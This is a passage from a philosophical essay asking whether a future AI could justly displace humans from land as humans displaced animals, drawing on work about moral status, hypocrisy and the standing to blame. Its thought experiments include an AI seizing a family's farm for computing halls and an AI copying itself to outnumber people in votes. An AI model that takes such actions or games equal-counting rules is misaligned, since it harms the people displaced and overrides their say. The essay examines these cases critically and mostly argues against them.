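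These experiments were about vaccines, not land, but they suggest that many people who accept step 1 would reject step 2, because their real reason is partiality. Kahane and Caviola suspect that this partiality is partly a bias, since people who favour their own species more strongly also tend to have more racist and sexist attitudes. Williams replied to the comparison with racism that racists, when challenged, have always had to invent further reasons, such as the supposed stupidity of their victims, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason by itself. He admitted that a critic could take this as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes.

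### What "better" measures

People who accept the better-use argument still have to say what makes one use better than another. Suppose a valley supports wild animals, then a farming town, and finally AI machinery. All the numbers here are invented. The valley has 400,000 animals with 0.1 units of welfare each per year, and later 3,000 people with 10 units each. The machinery either feels nothing or contains 1,000 minds with 60 units each. The weighted figures count animal welfare at one-twentieth of its value and the welfare of people and AI minds in full.

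| Invented yearly figures | Wild animals | Farming town | AI without feelings | AI with feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in millions of dollars | 0 | 40 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total welfare | 40,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Welfare weighted by moral status | 2,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 60,000 |

If "better" means more output, the town may displace the animals and the AI may displace the town, whether or not the AI feels anything. Locke similarly compared land by its yield. But output alone is a poor measure of value, because the machinery could keep producing more every year after everyone who could enjoy the results had died.

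Judging by total welfare reverses what most people think. On these numbers, the animals have more total welfare than the town, so the farmers were wrong to take the valley from them, but an AI with feelings would do no wrong by taking it from the people. This assumes that the animals' lives are good on the whole. If the average animal had less than zero welfare, even machinery that felt nothing would be better than the wild valley.

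Nozick described this way of counting as a table with a row for each policy and a column for each organism. A utilitarian adds up the welfare in each row, counting a person's column the same as a frog's, and chooses the policy with the highest sum.

If the AI feels nothing, weighting welfare by moral status gives the usual verdicts that the town may displace the animals and the AI may not displace the town. If the AI has feelings, the town can keep the valley only if an AI mind's welfare counts for less than half as much as a person's. Schwitzgebel and Garza would ask what relevant difference justifies the lower weight, and they would not accept artificiality as an answer.

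The weight given to animals is just as open to dispute. If it were above three-quarters, the animals would keep the valley. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whose work Kahane and Caviola discuss, thinks that the same pain matters more in a human than in an animal. But he also considers people's present treatment of animals a moral horror, so believing that humans have higher status doesn't necessarily favour the farmer.

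The AI with feelings resembles what Nozick called a utility monster, a being that gains far more from each sacrifice than its victims lose. He used it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone to give way to such a being. Schwitzgebel and Garza think AIs of this kind may be possible, because anyone who could build a machine that feels joy could probably build one that feels much more joy than a human.

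One way to avoid this result is to stop adding up welfare and give every rational being an equal share. But Schwitzgebel and Garza describe an AI that could exploit this rule by splitting into a million minds, each of which collects a benefit and casts a vote, and then merging again. In the valley, the AI's 1,000 minds could copy themselves until they outnumbered the 3,000 people in the town.

Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that some possible AI could probably have more of whatever people value than a human does, unless what people value is natural humanity itself. This supports step 3, which says only that an AI *could* stand to humans as humans stand to animals. AI Impacts, in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, attributes human dominance over other species, including in conflicts over land, mainly to superior cognitive abilities. An AI might have the same advantage over people, but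 greater power would not be enough to establish step 3, because the farmer does not justify draining the marsh by his power over the frogs.

Step 3 also assumes that what matters is how the two sides compare. Williams questioned this assumption when discussing an argument he attributed to Nozick, that people who claim a right to eat less intelligent animals must give the same right to visitors who are as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above the animals. Williams replied that meat-eaters may be thinking of how little the animals understand, not how far they fall below humans. The farmer could similarly say that the frogs cannot make plans for the marsh or understand what it means to lose it, and that this would be true even if humans had never existed. His great-grandchildren can do both, even if the AI is much cleverer than they are.

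## Whether humans who displace animals may complain of being displaced

When the AI comes to take the farm, the great-grandchildren may protest that nobody has the right to drive them off the land they live on. The AI could answer that their own family did the same to the frogs. Logicians call this reply tu quoque, Latin for "you too", because it answers a complaint by pointing out that the complainer does the same thing. Someone who replies this way may only want to show that the family is in no position to object, whereas someone who uses the four-step argument wants to show that the AI may take the farm.

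### Why logic textbooks call the reply a fallacy

A father who smokes tells his son not to, because smoking is unhealthy and addictive, and the son points out that his father smokes too. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, uses this example to explain the textbook objection to tu quoque arguments. The father's habit does not make cigarettes any healthier, so the son cannot conclude from it that the advice is bad. Similarly, if driving people off their land is wrong, it is still wrong when the people who say so live on a drained marsh where wild animals used to live.

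Aikin thinks the textbooks are too quick to dismiss charges of hypocrisy, because hypocrisy can be indirect evidence. Someone who regularly ignores his own advice may not believe it, or may have poor judgement about the subject, and either would be a reason not to take his word. But the family's complaint doesn't depend on their word, because the AI can check for itself that they live on the farm and will die or have to leave when the water stops.

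Aikin also limits when a charge of hypocrisy is fair:

- The circumstances must be similar. A child sent to bed at half past seven cannot fairly complain that his father stays up later, because adults need less sleep.
- The behaviour must be a habit. A vegetarian who once gave in to a plate of ribs is weak-willed but sincere.
- The acts must be the speaker's own mature acts, and fairly recent. An atheist is not a hypocrite because he was once an altar boy.

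The requirement of similar circumstances is the hardest for the AI to meet. The family is hypocritical only if displacing frogs is relevantly like displacing people, which is the point in dispute. If some difference justifies judging the two cases differently, the family's protest is no more hypocritical than the father's bedtime rule. The AI therefore cannot use the charge of hypocrisy to prove that there is no such difference.

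Hypocrisy can also be evidence that a principle is too demanding. If even people who condemn displacement go on eating bread made from grain grown on drained land, perhaps nobody can live by the principle. Aikin replies to an argument of this kind about Al Gore, who campaigned against global warming while travelling by plane. He argues that Gore had strong reason to avoid looking like a hypocrite, so the fact that he still flew suggests how few alternatives society has developed, which was part of Gore's complaint. Aikin compares him to a passenger in a train robbery who says that everyone should rush the robber but does not do it alone.

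A family that condemned all displacement could defend eating bread because people need food. It would find eating beef harder to defend, since livestock take up most farmland and many people could easily eat less meat. Even if a principle against displacement is too demanding for hungry humans, it may not be too demanding for an AI that could build its data centers in a desert.

Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, describes the traditional view that these replies are legitimate requests for coherence but not good arguments. This seems right about the farm. The family should explain why frogs and people differ, but the AI may be acting wrongly even if they never manage to.

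### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

A stronger version of the reply concedes that the AI may be acting wrongly but denies that humans have the standing, or right, to blame it. The best-known treatment of this idea is *Casting the First Stone* (2006), by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen began with an Israeli ambassador who had said on BBC radio that no grievance could justify Palestinians in deliberately targeting civilians. He asked who is entitled to make such a condemnation, even if it is true.

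*A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (Todd, 2019) quotes Cohen at length on how an accused person can respond. They can deny the act, justify or excuse it, or challenge the critic's right to condemn it. Cohen identifies two ways of making this last challenge. The first is "Look who's talking". If Shapiro scolds Goldstein for missing an evening at their club, Goldstein can answer that Shapiro missed two the week before. Unless Shapiro can point to a relevant difference, he loses his power to condemn, whether or not his criticism was sound. The second is "You're involved in it yourself". A Nazi officer cannot condemn a subordinate for obeying the officer's own orders, although everybody else can.

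R. Jay Wallace, another philosopher whom Todd quotes, tried to explain what is wrong with hypocritical blame. Everyone has an interest in avoiding other people's disapproval. When a habitual liar blames someone else for lying and never examines his own conduct, he exposes the other person to disapproval while shielding himself from it. He thereby treats his own interests as more important, which Wallace thinks violates the equal standing of persons. A liar who blamed himself just as severely would not make this mistake.

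Wallace's account applies only partly to the farm family. They blame the AI for removing people, whereas their great-grandfather removed frogs by draining a marsh. This is a double standard only if the two are the same kind of offence, and the equal standing of persons does not imply that they are, because most people do not count frogs as persons. If the family instead blamed the AI for draining a marsh but excused their great-grandfather for doing so, they would be holding it to a stricter standard than themselves, and Wallace's objection would apply, at least if the AI is a person.

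Todd objects that Wallace bases the fault on what the hypocrite owes to the person he blames. A cruel man can be a hypocrite when he rages at King Joffrey, a villain in *Game of Thrones*, but nobody owes anything to a fictional character. Todd instead holds that people lose standing to blame when they lack commitment to the values that condemn the act. He imagines a shopkeeper who would love to shoplift but has no car to reach other shops. Todd argues that this shopkeeper has no more right to be outraged when someone steals from him than a practising shoplifter would. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends explanations like Wallace's against three recent challenges.

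If Todd is right, the family's standing to complain depends on which value they appeal to. They may say that nobody should destroy the home of any creature that can suffer just because a better use for the land has come along, but most people who live comfortably on drained marshes are not committed to that value. If the family say only that nobody should drive people from their homes, they can be fully committed to that value regardless of what happened to the frogs that lived on the marsh.

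Todd also thinks people can regain standing. He describes a man who abandoned his wife and baby at 25 but is a devoted husband and father at 45. He may blame a 25-year-old who abandons his family, though he cannot claim not to understand it. A farmer who had come to regret draining a marsh could likewise condemn the AI, even on the frogs' behalf.

Some philosophers doubt that standing matters this much. Yaure (2025), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, reports an objection by Macalester Bell, who argues that blame can reveal a fault in the blamer and still be appropriate. Yaure goes further, arguing that hypocrisy matters only as evidence that the blame is mistaken or out of proportion. If the blame is accurate and proportionate, it is unclear what is left to object to in it. On this view the AI's reply may still be useful, because it draws attention to how calmly the family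 accepts what happened to the frogs. They may be exaggerating the wrong done to themselves or underestimating the wrong done to the frogs.

### Whether losing the right to complain means losing the right not to be harmed

The philosopher Saul Smilansky presented a puzzle about such complaints in *The Paradox of Moral Complaint* (2006). Anyone who suffers a wrong seems to have grounds for complaint, yet someone who has wronged others in the same way seems to have none. The blog post *Moral Constraint and Complaint* (2008) gives the example of a car thief whose own car is stolen. The thief seems to have no right to complain, but this does not make it right to treat wrongdoers as they have treated others. It would presumably be wrong to torture a torturer even if he had no standing to object.

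In *Is There a Paradox of Moral Complaint?*, Shaham (2011) argues that the conflict is not a true paradox and can be resolved, for instance when the wrongdoer has already been punished. *A Second-Personal Solution to the Paradox of Moral Complaint* (2020) argues that wrongdoers such as the thief, by ignoring other people's demands, lose the right to have others respect their own. But they keep their dignity, which gives other people moral reasons not to mistreat them, so wronging them is still impermissible.

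Even if the family had lost all standing to complain, the AI would need a separate argument to show that they had forfeited their right not to be harmed. People can forfeit parts of that right, as when a victim uses force to stop an attacker or a court imprisons a thief. But the force has to serve to stop the attack, and the punishment has to fit the crime. An AI that takes the farm for computing halls is neither stopping an attack nor punishing a crime, and the halls will not bring back the herons. An AI that drove the family out to flood the marsh again could at least say that it was acting for the animals, but it would still have to show that nothing milder would work.

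The family can also object without blaming anyone. Todd's account covers blame in the sense of indignation or resentment, which he distinguishes from judging that someone is blameworthy. Even if the family had no right to be indignant, they could still judge correctly that the AI was wronging them, ask it to stop and block the road. Someone who had always defended the marsh could also condemn the AI on the family's behalf, despite the family's hypocrisy, just as Cohen says outsiders may condemn the Nazi subordinate.

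### Which humans the charge applies to

The AI's reply treats "humans" as a single party that displaced the animals and now complains. But by the time the AI arrives, the man who drained the marsh is dead. His great-grandchildren did not cut the ditches, but they may be complicit in the displacement because they keep the ditches clear and live on the wheat. In the versions Yaure discusses, people complicit in a wrong lose standing only if they have not made adequate efforts to put it right. The family might keep its standing by letting some of the land flood again, though it is hard to say how much would be enough.

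The family's baby has not harmed any frogs, and neither have people who are not yet born. An adult can complain on behalf of the baby, who is too young to complain. The adult's own record should not count against the baby, just as a lawyer convicted of theft can still truthfully say that someone robbed her client.

Some peoples have also converted very little land. The Hadza of northern Tanzania, for example, have traditionally lived by hunting and gathering. Todd's shopkeeper example suggests that even they might lack standing to complain if they would gladly have drained marshes with excavators. But the AI would need evidence about what the Hadza themselves value, and could not infer it from what other peoples did.

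The AI might answer that humanity as a whole is responsible, but humanity has no way of making decisions as a group. A company has one, as does a government that issues permits to clear land, which is why each can be held responsible as a group. Humanity never decided how much of the world's land to farm. Billions of people made separate decisions, often with little choice. People who could have changed the practice together, such as voters and shoppers in rich countries, may share responsibility for failing to do so, but a subsistence farmer is much less responsible. Since the AI would eventually displace everyone, it would displace many people it could not accuse of anything.

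### Whether the AI has standing to make the charge

A charge of hypocrisy is itself a criticism, so the family can question the AI's standing to make it. The AI wants the same forty hectares and does not intend to return them to the frogs. If it condemns the great-grandfather for taking the marsh, it is condemning a displacement it is about to benefit from while carrying out another.

The AI might say that it isn't condemning him. Todd notes that when young people remind their parents that the parents also went to parties with alcohol, they often mean that such parties are harmless. The AI could similarly mean that displacing the frogs wasn't wrong and that displacing the family isn't either. But then the family has no past wrong to be hypocritical about, and the AI has gone back to the argument from consistency. If the AI insists that draining the marsh was wrong, its own plans are probably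 wrong for the same reason.

The AI could also use Cohen's other reply and tell humans that they are involved in what it does, because they built it. Cohen thinks people can lose their standing to criticize an act if they gave someone the means to do it. Todd disagrees, and imagines a Nazi commander who secretly opposes the regime. To keep up appearances, the commander has to send someone to check a fence for escaping prisoners, so he picks the guard most likely to let them go. The guard raises the alarm. Todd argues that the commander may still blame the guard, even though he gave the order, because he was committed to saving the prisoners.

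An engineer who did everything she could to make the AI leave people alone would be in much the same position as this commander. A successionist who had hoped that AI would replace humanity would have little ground to complain when it did. The family on the farm only grew wheat and had no part in building the AI.

All this assumes that the AI can deserve blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely accept that a blameworthy agent must be able to reflect, reason and carry out decisions about how to behave. Mosquitoes and earthquakes can't do this, so they don't deserve blame for the harm they cause. If the AI were more like an earthquake, people's standing to blame it wouldn't matter, and they could protect themselves from it whatever they had done to animals.

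### Golden rules between stronger and weaker beings

The golden rule tells people to treat others as they would wish to be treated. Some writers have adapted it to unequal parties, and their versions do not depend on whether anyone has standing to complain.

In the forty-seventh of his *Letters to Lucilius*, the Roman philosopher Seneca advised slave owners to treat their inferiors as they would want a superior to treat them. His moral reason was that slaves are born, breathe and die just as their masters do. His prudential reason was that well-born people had become slaves before, and a young master might yet have a master himself. Neither reason extends easily to frogs, because Seneca, as a Stoic, thought that animals lacked the rationality that slaves and masters share, and a farmer cannot become a frog. But the farmer's descendants might well acquire a superior, so they can ask how they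 would want it to treat them.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who wrote about machines more intelligent than people, called a rule of this kind the "meta-golden rule". As a moral principle, it does not require the superior to exist, because the farmer only has to imagine being the weaker party. But the rule does not specify which inferiors count. The farmer also displaces reeds and bacteria, and hardly anyone thinks he should treat them as he would want an AI to treat him. If frogs count because they can suffer, their suffering is already a reason to spare them, and the comparison with AI only prompts the farmer to think about it.

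The meta-golden rule also applies to the AI, which might one day face something more capable than itself. The farmer's failure to follow the rule does not excuse the AI from following it, just as one driver's speeding does not permit the next driver to speed. Someone who accepts the rule as a moral principle therefore has a reason to criticise both the farmer and the AI.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes a version for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more intelligent than humans. He calls it "recurprocity", a blend of recursion and reciprocity. It holds that a being "can (hope to)" receive from a superior species roughly the treatment it gives to inferior ones. An ASI might treat humans well because it hopes that its own successor will treat it well. Van Belle has high confidence in the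 principle, but he calls his confidence levels subjective and says that no empirical evidence supports the list of principles that includes it.

This is a prudential reason only if the ASI's conduct would affect what its successor does. The successor would have to know how the ASI had treated humans and care about it, and Van Belle does not show why it would. He is equally confident of another principle on his list, that ASIs will put their own needs above those of humans, and he doubts that humans could claim special treatment for having created them.

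Humans who apply recurprocity to themselves are in the same position. Whether better treatment of animals would influence an AI depends on how AI systems develop, and can't be settled by the principle. The principle also doesn't justify the AI in taking the farm. People who have drained marshes may have less reason to hope for mercy, but an AI can still wrong people who had no reason to expect better treatment.

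## Whether any being could have a higher moral status than persons

The most common way to defend the farmer while condemning the AI is to say that people outrank animals morally and nothing outranks people. If this is right, the four-step argument fails at step 3, because an AI could be far cleverer and more powerful than the family without outranking them as they outrank the frogs. Philosophers have argued about whether anything could outrank people since at least 2009, when Allen Buchanan and Jeff McMahan considered what would follow if genetic engineering produced people with much greater mental capacities than anyone has today. Their arguments apply equally to a machine with such capacities, as long as it has a mind that can matter morally.

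### Status as a function of capacity

Suppose that moral status depends on a single measurable capacity, such as the capacity to act on reasons. Let *c* be how much of the capacity a being has and *s* its moral status, which one can think of as the weight its interests carry compared with similar interests of an ordinary adult. In this invented example, an ordinary adult has *c* = 100 and *s* = 1, a mouse has *c* = 2 and the AI successor has *c* = 1,000.

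On a threshold view, all beings above some level of the capacity have equal status. A simple version gives *s* = 0.1 to beings below *c* = 50 and *s* = 1 to everyone else. On a scalar view, status rises with capacity and has no upper limit, for instance *s* = *c*/100. A stepped view has more than one threshold, so *s* might be 0.1 below 50, 1 from 50 up to 500, and 10 from 500 upwards. Other philosophers hold that every being that can feel has the same status, which Kagan calls unitarianism in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*.

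| View | Mouse (2) | Ordinary adult (100) | Gifted adult (120) | AI (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scalar | 0.02 | 1 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Stepped | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Unitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The family has to rely on the threshold view because it is the only one of the four that gives people a higher moral status than the mouse without giving the AI a higher status than people.

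*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) describes a milder scalar view, on which status keeps rising but levels off towards a ceiling. If *s* = 2*c*/(*c* + 100), for example, an ordinary adult still has a status of 1, the AI has about 1.8, and no being reaches 2, however capable. The AI would outrank the family on this view, but by much less than the family outranks the mouse.

### Buchanan's threshold

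Buchanan defends a threshold based on respect. He argues that persons deserve a special kind of respect because they can hold one another accountable by giving reasons and responding to them. He also assumes that all beings with the characteristics sufficient for being a person have the same moral status, which he calls the Moral Equality Assumption. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, explains the idea by contrasting personhood with wealth. More money always makes someone wealthier, but once a being can reason well enough to count as a person, reasoning better does not make it more of one.

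The family, unlike frogs, can tell the AI why they want to stay on the farm, make an agreement with it and apologise if they break it. The AI could do these things faster and with fewer mistakes, but they would still be the same things, so in Buchanan's account it would be one more person, with no higher moral status than the rest. He thinks that improving a person's capacities would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and hardly anyone concludes that the better reasoners matter more.

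Buchanan found the idea of a higher moral status than that of persons unconvincing as long as nobody could describe what a higher threshold would be like. He did not claim to have proved that such a status is impossible, and he warned against mistaking a failure to imagine it for a contradiction in the idea.

### McMahan and degrees of inviolability

If persons are inviolable, meaning that nobody may sacrifice them even for the greater benefit of others, it is hard to see how any being could have stronger protection. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, answers that hardly anyone believes persons are inviolable in this absolute sense. Most people would allow killing one innocent person if that were the only way to stop a very large number of murders. McMahan concludes that all beings are violable to some degree, animals very easily and persons hardly at all,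 which leaves room for beings even less violable than persons.

McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and who also live longer and can have much better lives. Suppose everyone agrees that killing one innocent person is permissible only to save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would justify killing one ordinary person, while killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. Supra-persons would then be above a second threshold, with a moral status equal to one another's and higher than ours.

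McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere improvement. But he points out that the capacities people cite to explain their own status, such as self-consciousness, emerged from the combined improvement of simpler capacities that animals also have. Further improvement might produce other new capacities. He suggests that supra-persons might have the kind of free will that many people believe they have but many philosophers think people lack. Or they might directly experience other individuals' mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which would be better for moral agency than ordinary empathy.

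These examples show that a higher status is conceivable, and McMahan says they prove no more than that. They also imply that an AI would need a morally important capacity that people lack. Doing everything people do a thousand times faster would not be enough. An AI that could feel the family's distress as the family feels it would have a stronger claim to higher status than one that was merely good at logistics, but it would probably also be more reluctant to take the farm.

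McMahan mainly discusses a difficulty lower down the scale. The baby on the farm cannot yet give reasons or be accountable to anyone, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. Kahane and Caviola's participants were much readier to sacrifice chimpanzees than humans with lower mental capacities, and McMahan thinks no one has shown how to justify this difference. The baby's potential might explain its status, but not that of people who lack such potential. Membership of the human species would cover them, but then a different species could in principle rank higher than ours, and we might need a biologist to determine whether it did.

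### DeGrazia's challenge

David DeGrazia, another American philosopher, responded to Buchanan's request for a description of higher beings. In his story, set in 2145, genetic enhancement has produced a population of "post-persons". They typically speak ten to twelve languages and can easily detect how their upbringing and biology bias their thinking. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, judge as well under stress as at leisure, and regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. Some of them come to believe that they alone are almost inviolable, and that they may sacrifice ordinary persons whenever this would do more good than harm.

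DeGrazia is unsure whether post-persons would be right to rank themselves above persons, but he thinks they would have about as much justification as persons have for ranking themselves above animals. Buchanan might answer that persons and post-persons can both be accountable, whereas animals cannot. DeGrazia replies that accountability comes in degrees. A trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite family friends. If that is too little for full moral status, post-persons could argue that persons' accountability is too little as well.

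Buchanan was not persuaded by the example of the dog. If a being can respond to reasons, others should argue with it instead of manipulating it, and may hold it responsible for what it does. He could not see how having more of this capacity would make a comparable difference to how others should treat it. He also thought DeGrazia had to either give every degree of the capacity its own moral status or say where the second threshold lies, and DeGrazia had not said where.

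Buchanan has the stronger argument about accountability in this exchange. The owner trains the dog not to bite, but nobody discusses with it whether biting is wrong. A post-person could discuss this with any adult human and might learn from the discussion. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* nonetheless defends a stronger conclusion than DeGrazia's, arguing that people who base status on respect are committed to giving radically enhanced persons a higher threshold.

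DeGrazia is tempted to give up the idea that moral status comes in levels. He suggests that any being with feelings and interests has the same status, and that differences in what beings have at stake can explain why we should treat them differently. If four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat that can hold only four, the people may throw the dog overboard because it has less to lose by dying than any of them. DeGrazia thinks this view would require people to harm animals far less than they do now.

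On this view, the AI cannot have a higher moral status than the family, but it can still have more at stake. Like Nozick's utility monster, it could gain more than the family lost, even if its interests did not count for more in themselves. The family could then be sacrificed, like the dog in the lifeboat, because they had less to lose, even though their moral status was equal to the AI's.

### Agar's argument for higher levels

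Agar agrees with DeGrazia that post-persons are possible and tries to explain why they are hard to describe. He distinguishes a strong threshold, above which no improvement changes a being's status, from a weak threshold, above which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A school that teaches Spanish uses weak thresholds when it places students in introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary in ability without needing separate classes, but there is still a class above them. The equal moral status of all existing persons fits a weak threshold just as well as a strong one.

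According to Agar, if a higher moral status depends on a way of reasoning, we should expect to be unable to describe it. Anyone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. Similarly, anyone who really understood the reasoning that makes a being a post-person could do some of it, however clumsily, and would therefore be a post-person. Agar thinks we should instead defer to sincere beings who reason better than we do, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

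Agar then argues that such beings would probably recognise levels of moral status above personhood. He says we already know of three levels: rocks have no status, sentient animals such as sheep and toads have some, and persons have more. He also holds that the ability to reason about what to do, unlike knowledge of English, has no upper limit. Since there are three levels within the small range we have observed, he thinks it unlikely that there are no more in the unlimited range above us. He compares this to the search for intelligent life on other planets, and considers his argument stronger because it starts from three cases instead of one.

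Agar's count of three levels is generous, since it includes rocks, which have no moral status, and separates sheep from people, whom a unitarian would place on the same level. Even on this count, each new level came with a new kind of capacity, first feeling and then reasoning. This pattern fits McMahan's suggestion about new capacities better than it fits the idea that enough additional reasoning must eventually reach another level.

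Deferring to the AI would also be risky for the family. An AI that declared itself superior would be judging its own claim to the farm, whereas mathematicians gain nothing if Agar believes them about 0.999…. Better reasoning does not guarantee that the AI would be sincere or impartial. People have the same conflict of interest when they judge that nothing could outrank them, a belief that McMahan calls "too congenial to be true".

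### Schwitzgebel's three routes to superhuman standing

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes three ways in which a future being, including an AI, might come to matter more than a human:

- It might have far more of something that already counts, such as happiness, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play.
- It might have a morally important capacity that humans lack and cannot even conceive of, as sea turtles cannot conceive of cryptocurrency.
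- It might not be countable as one individual, because it splits and merges at will or consists of many overlapping minds.

Schwitzgebel himself points out a difficulty with the first route. People with intense emotions don't deserve more consideration than calm people, and unusually productive workers don't deserve more than others. If some amount of happiness or rationality is enough for full status, superhumans would merely have more than enough. To have a higher status, they would need so much more that the difference became one of kind. Otherwise they would matter more only in practice, as when a utilitarian saves a human before a mouse because the human has more to experience.

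The second route is harder to rule out for anyone who thinks that several capacities contribute to moral status, since humans have no obvious claim to all of them. Someone who thinks that only one thing matters, such as pleasure, can reject the route.

The third route does not require any being to outrank a person. Schwitzgebel finds the rule of one person, one point attractive, but it works only when the number of persons is definite. If the AI could reasonably count as one person or as three thousand, agreeing that it is the family's equal would not determine how much its interests should weigh against theirs. A threshold view would protect the family from this problem only if it also forbade sacrificing a few persons to benefit many.

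### The cost of a scalar view

A scalar view of moral status easily explains why people outrank frogs, but it also allows for beings that outrank people. Kagan starts from the ideas that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees and that, unless something prevents it, beings with more of them should count for more. He accepts that there could then be "superior beings" with a higher status than ours, and finds this possibility humbling but not unacceptable.

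A more troubling consequence is what Kagan calls the problem of normal variation. In the table, the gifted adult has a status of 1.2 and the ordinary adult 1, so the view that ranks people above frogs also ranks some family members above others. Kagan is inclined to think these differences are real but too small to matter compared with the gap between any person and a fly. For readers who find this unacceptable, he offers a stepped view.

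Kagan argues that moral status should come in steps because moral rules have to suit the people who will follow them. People are bad at judging mental capacities precisely, so they would make many mistakes if they had to give every creature its own rank. Rules with about half a dozen levels would work better. One level might cover persons, another dolphins and great apes, and others dogs, rabbits, fish and insects. A dog that began to write poetry and discuss its plans for the summer would move up to the level of persons. Kagan adds that we might need a few more levels if we ever met superior beings.

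Kagan's solution depends on human limitations. An AI could perhaps measure each person's capacities accurately and apply a thousand levels of moral status without mistakes. If coarse rules are right only for beings who cannot manage finer ones, it is not clear why the AI should treat all humans as equals.

### The arbitrariness of thresholds

Anyone who adopts a threshold to avoid the problem with the scalar view has to explain why the threshold lies where it does. If it is at *c* = 50, a being with *c* = 50 has full status and a being with *c* = 49 does not, although the two are almost the same. This arbitrariness objection is about the threshold's position, so it is separate from the complaint that a threshold view ignores differences among persons, who are all above the threshold.

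The usual reply is that the threshold is vague but not arbitrary. No exact height makes a person tall, yet some people are clearly tall and others clearly are not. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* rejects this reply because a vague zone has edges too, and a being just inside it differs very little from one just outside. Vagueness is also harder to accept when a great deal depends on it. It is fine to tell children they may play outside until dark, but a rule that vague should not determine which beings people may kill.

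Another reply is that small changes sometimes produce a difference in kind, as when water freezes. But physics explains why water freezes at a particular temperature, and no comparable law explains why a particular amount of reasoning makes a being a person. If convention set the threshold for moral status, as it sets a school's pass mark, a society could exclude anyone it chose.

The paper concludes that theories of status need thresholds, but that beings just above a threshold can have at most a moderately higher status than beings just below it. Any large difference in status must come from how far beings are from the threshold. Suppose a dolphin is just below the threshold and a three-year-old child just above it. The child's interests can then count only somewhat more than the dolphin's. If all persons are equal, the same is true of an adult's interests. So one cannot consistently believe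 both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above every animal. The paper accepts the first claim and rejects the second. It suggests that protecting habitats crucial to animals such as apes can outweigh the expansion of commercial farming.

This is a serious problem for anyone clearing a forest where apes live, but a smaller one for the wheat farmer, because frogs are far below the line and could still have a much lower status than people. A defender of Buchanan could also deny that dolphins are just below the line, arguing that exchanging reasons is a new kind of capacity and not simply more of what dolphins have. That answer would have to count the three-year-old as having this capacity, even though she can exchange reasons only a little.

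The same argument limits how much status an AI could gain by crossing a second threshold, between persons and post-persons. If no threshold can mark a very large jump in status, an AI just above this one would rank only moderately higher than the people just below it. An AI far above it might still have a much higher status, unless status levels off above the threshold.

### What a higher status would permit

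Even if the AI had a higher moral status than the family, it would not follow that the AI may take their farm. In McMahan's example, killing one ordinary person is permissible only if it saves about 900 supra-persons. Nothing in the example implies that supra-persons may kill anyone for land. A higher status might mean only that rescuers should save the AI first, or that its vote should count for more.

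McMahan's example concerns a "supreme emergency", in which a sacrifice prevents a terrible harm, and such emergencies are rare. Agar worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice produces a great benefit. People perform lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys but not on other people, even when the medical benefits would be enormous. Post-persons might likewise find humans ideal for studying the diseases of post-persons, because the two would be so closely related. They might also want the matter in human bodies for computing. The AI's plan for the farm is an opportunity of this kind, since the AI wants more computing and faces no emergency.

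Agar sees two possible explanations of why nobody may sacrifice a person for such benefits. Persons might be protected because of what they can do, and the arrival of post-persons would not change that. Or they might be protected only because no other being involved has a higher status, so they would lose the protection once post-persons existed. Agar favours the second explanation because it generally seems permissible to use beings of lower status for the benefit of those above them, as when people feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys.

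But these examples support the first explanation just as well. A carrot has no protection because it cannot feel, and a monkey may have less protection than a person because it cannot reason about its life. Neither reason depends on what ranks above the carrot or the monkey. If every person died tomorrow, monkeys would have the highest status on Earth, but it seems odd that this would give them a stronger right not to be used in experiments by beings who later came to Earth.

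Agar concludes that we should avoid creating post-persons, even if they would always act justly, because just treatment could include sacrificing us. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) objects that Agar's evidence comes from a world in which people often treat animals unjustly. To predict how just post-persons would treat us, we should ask how animals would fare if people never wronged them. People might then compensate animals for any harm, leaving them no worse off than if people had never existed. Douglas also argues that the value of post-persons' lives could outweigh even uncompensated harm to ordinary persons. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only other animals. Adding them is not obviously wrong, although the animals will be worse off.

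How reassuring the first objection is depends on step 1 of the argument from consistency. If draining the marsh without compensation was just to the frogs, people can treat animals justly and still drain marshes, so the family have reason to worry. The second objection concerns whether to create such beings, not what they may do once they exist. Parents may have a child whose needs will leave the neighbours worse off, but that does not give the child a right to the neighbours' house. Douglas (2013) adds, in the abstract of *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, that reducing ordinary humans' immunity to permissible harm need not worsen the overall distribution of immunity among all beings. This would do little to reassure the family, whose own immunity would be reduced.

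### Nozick on beings above persons

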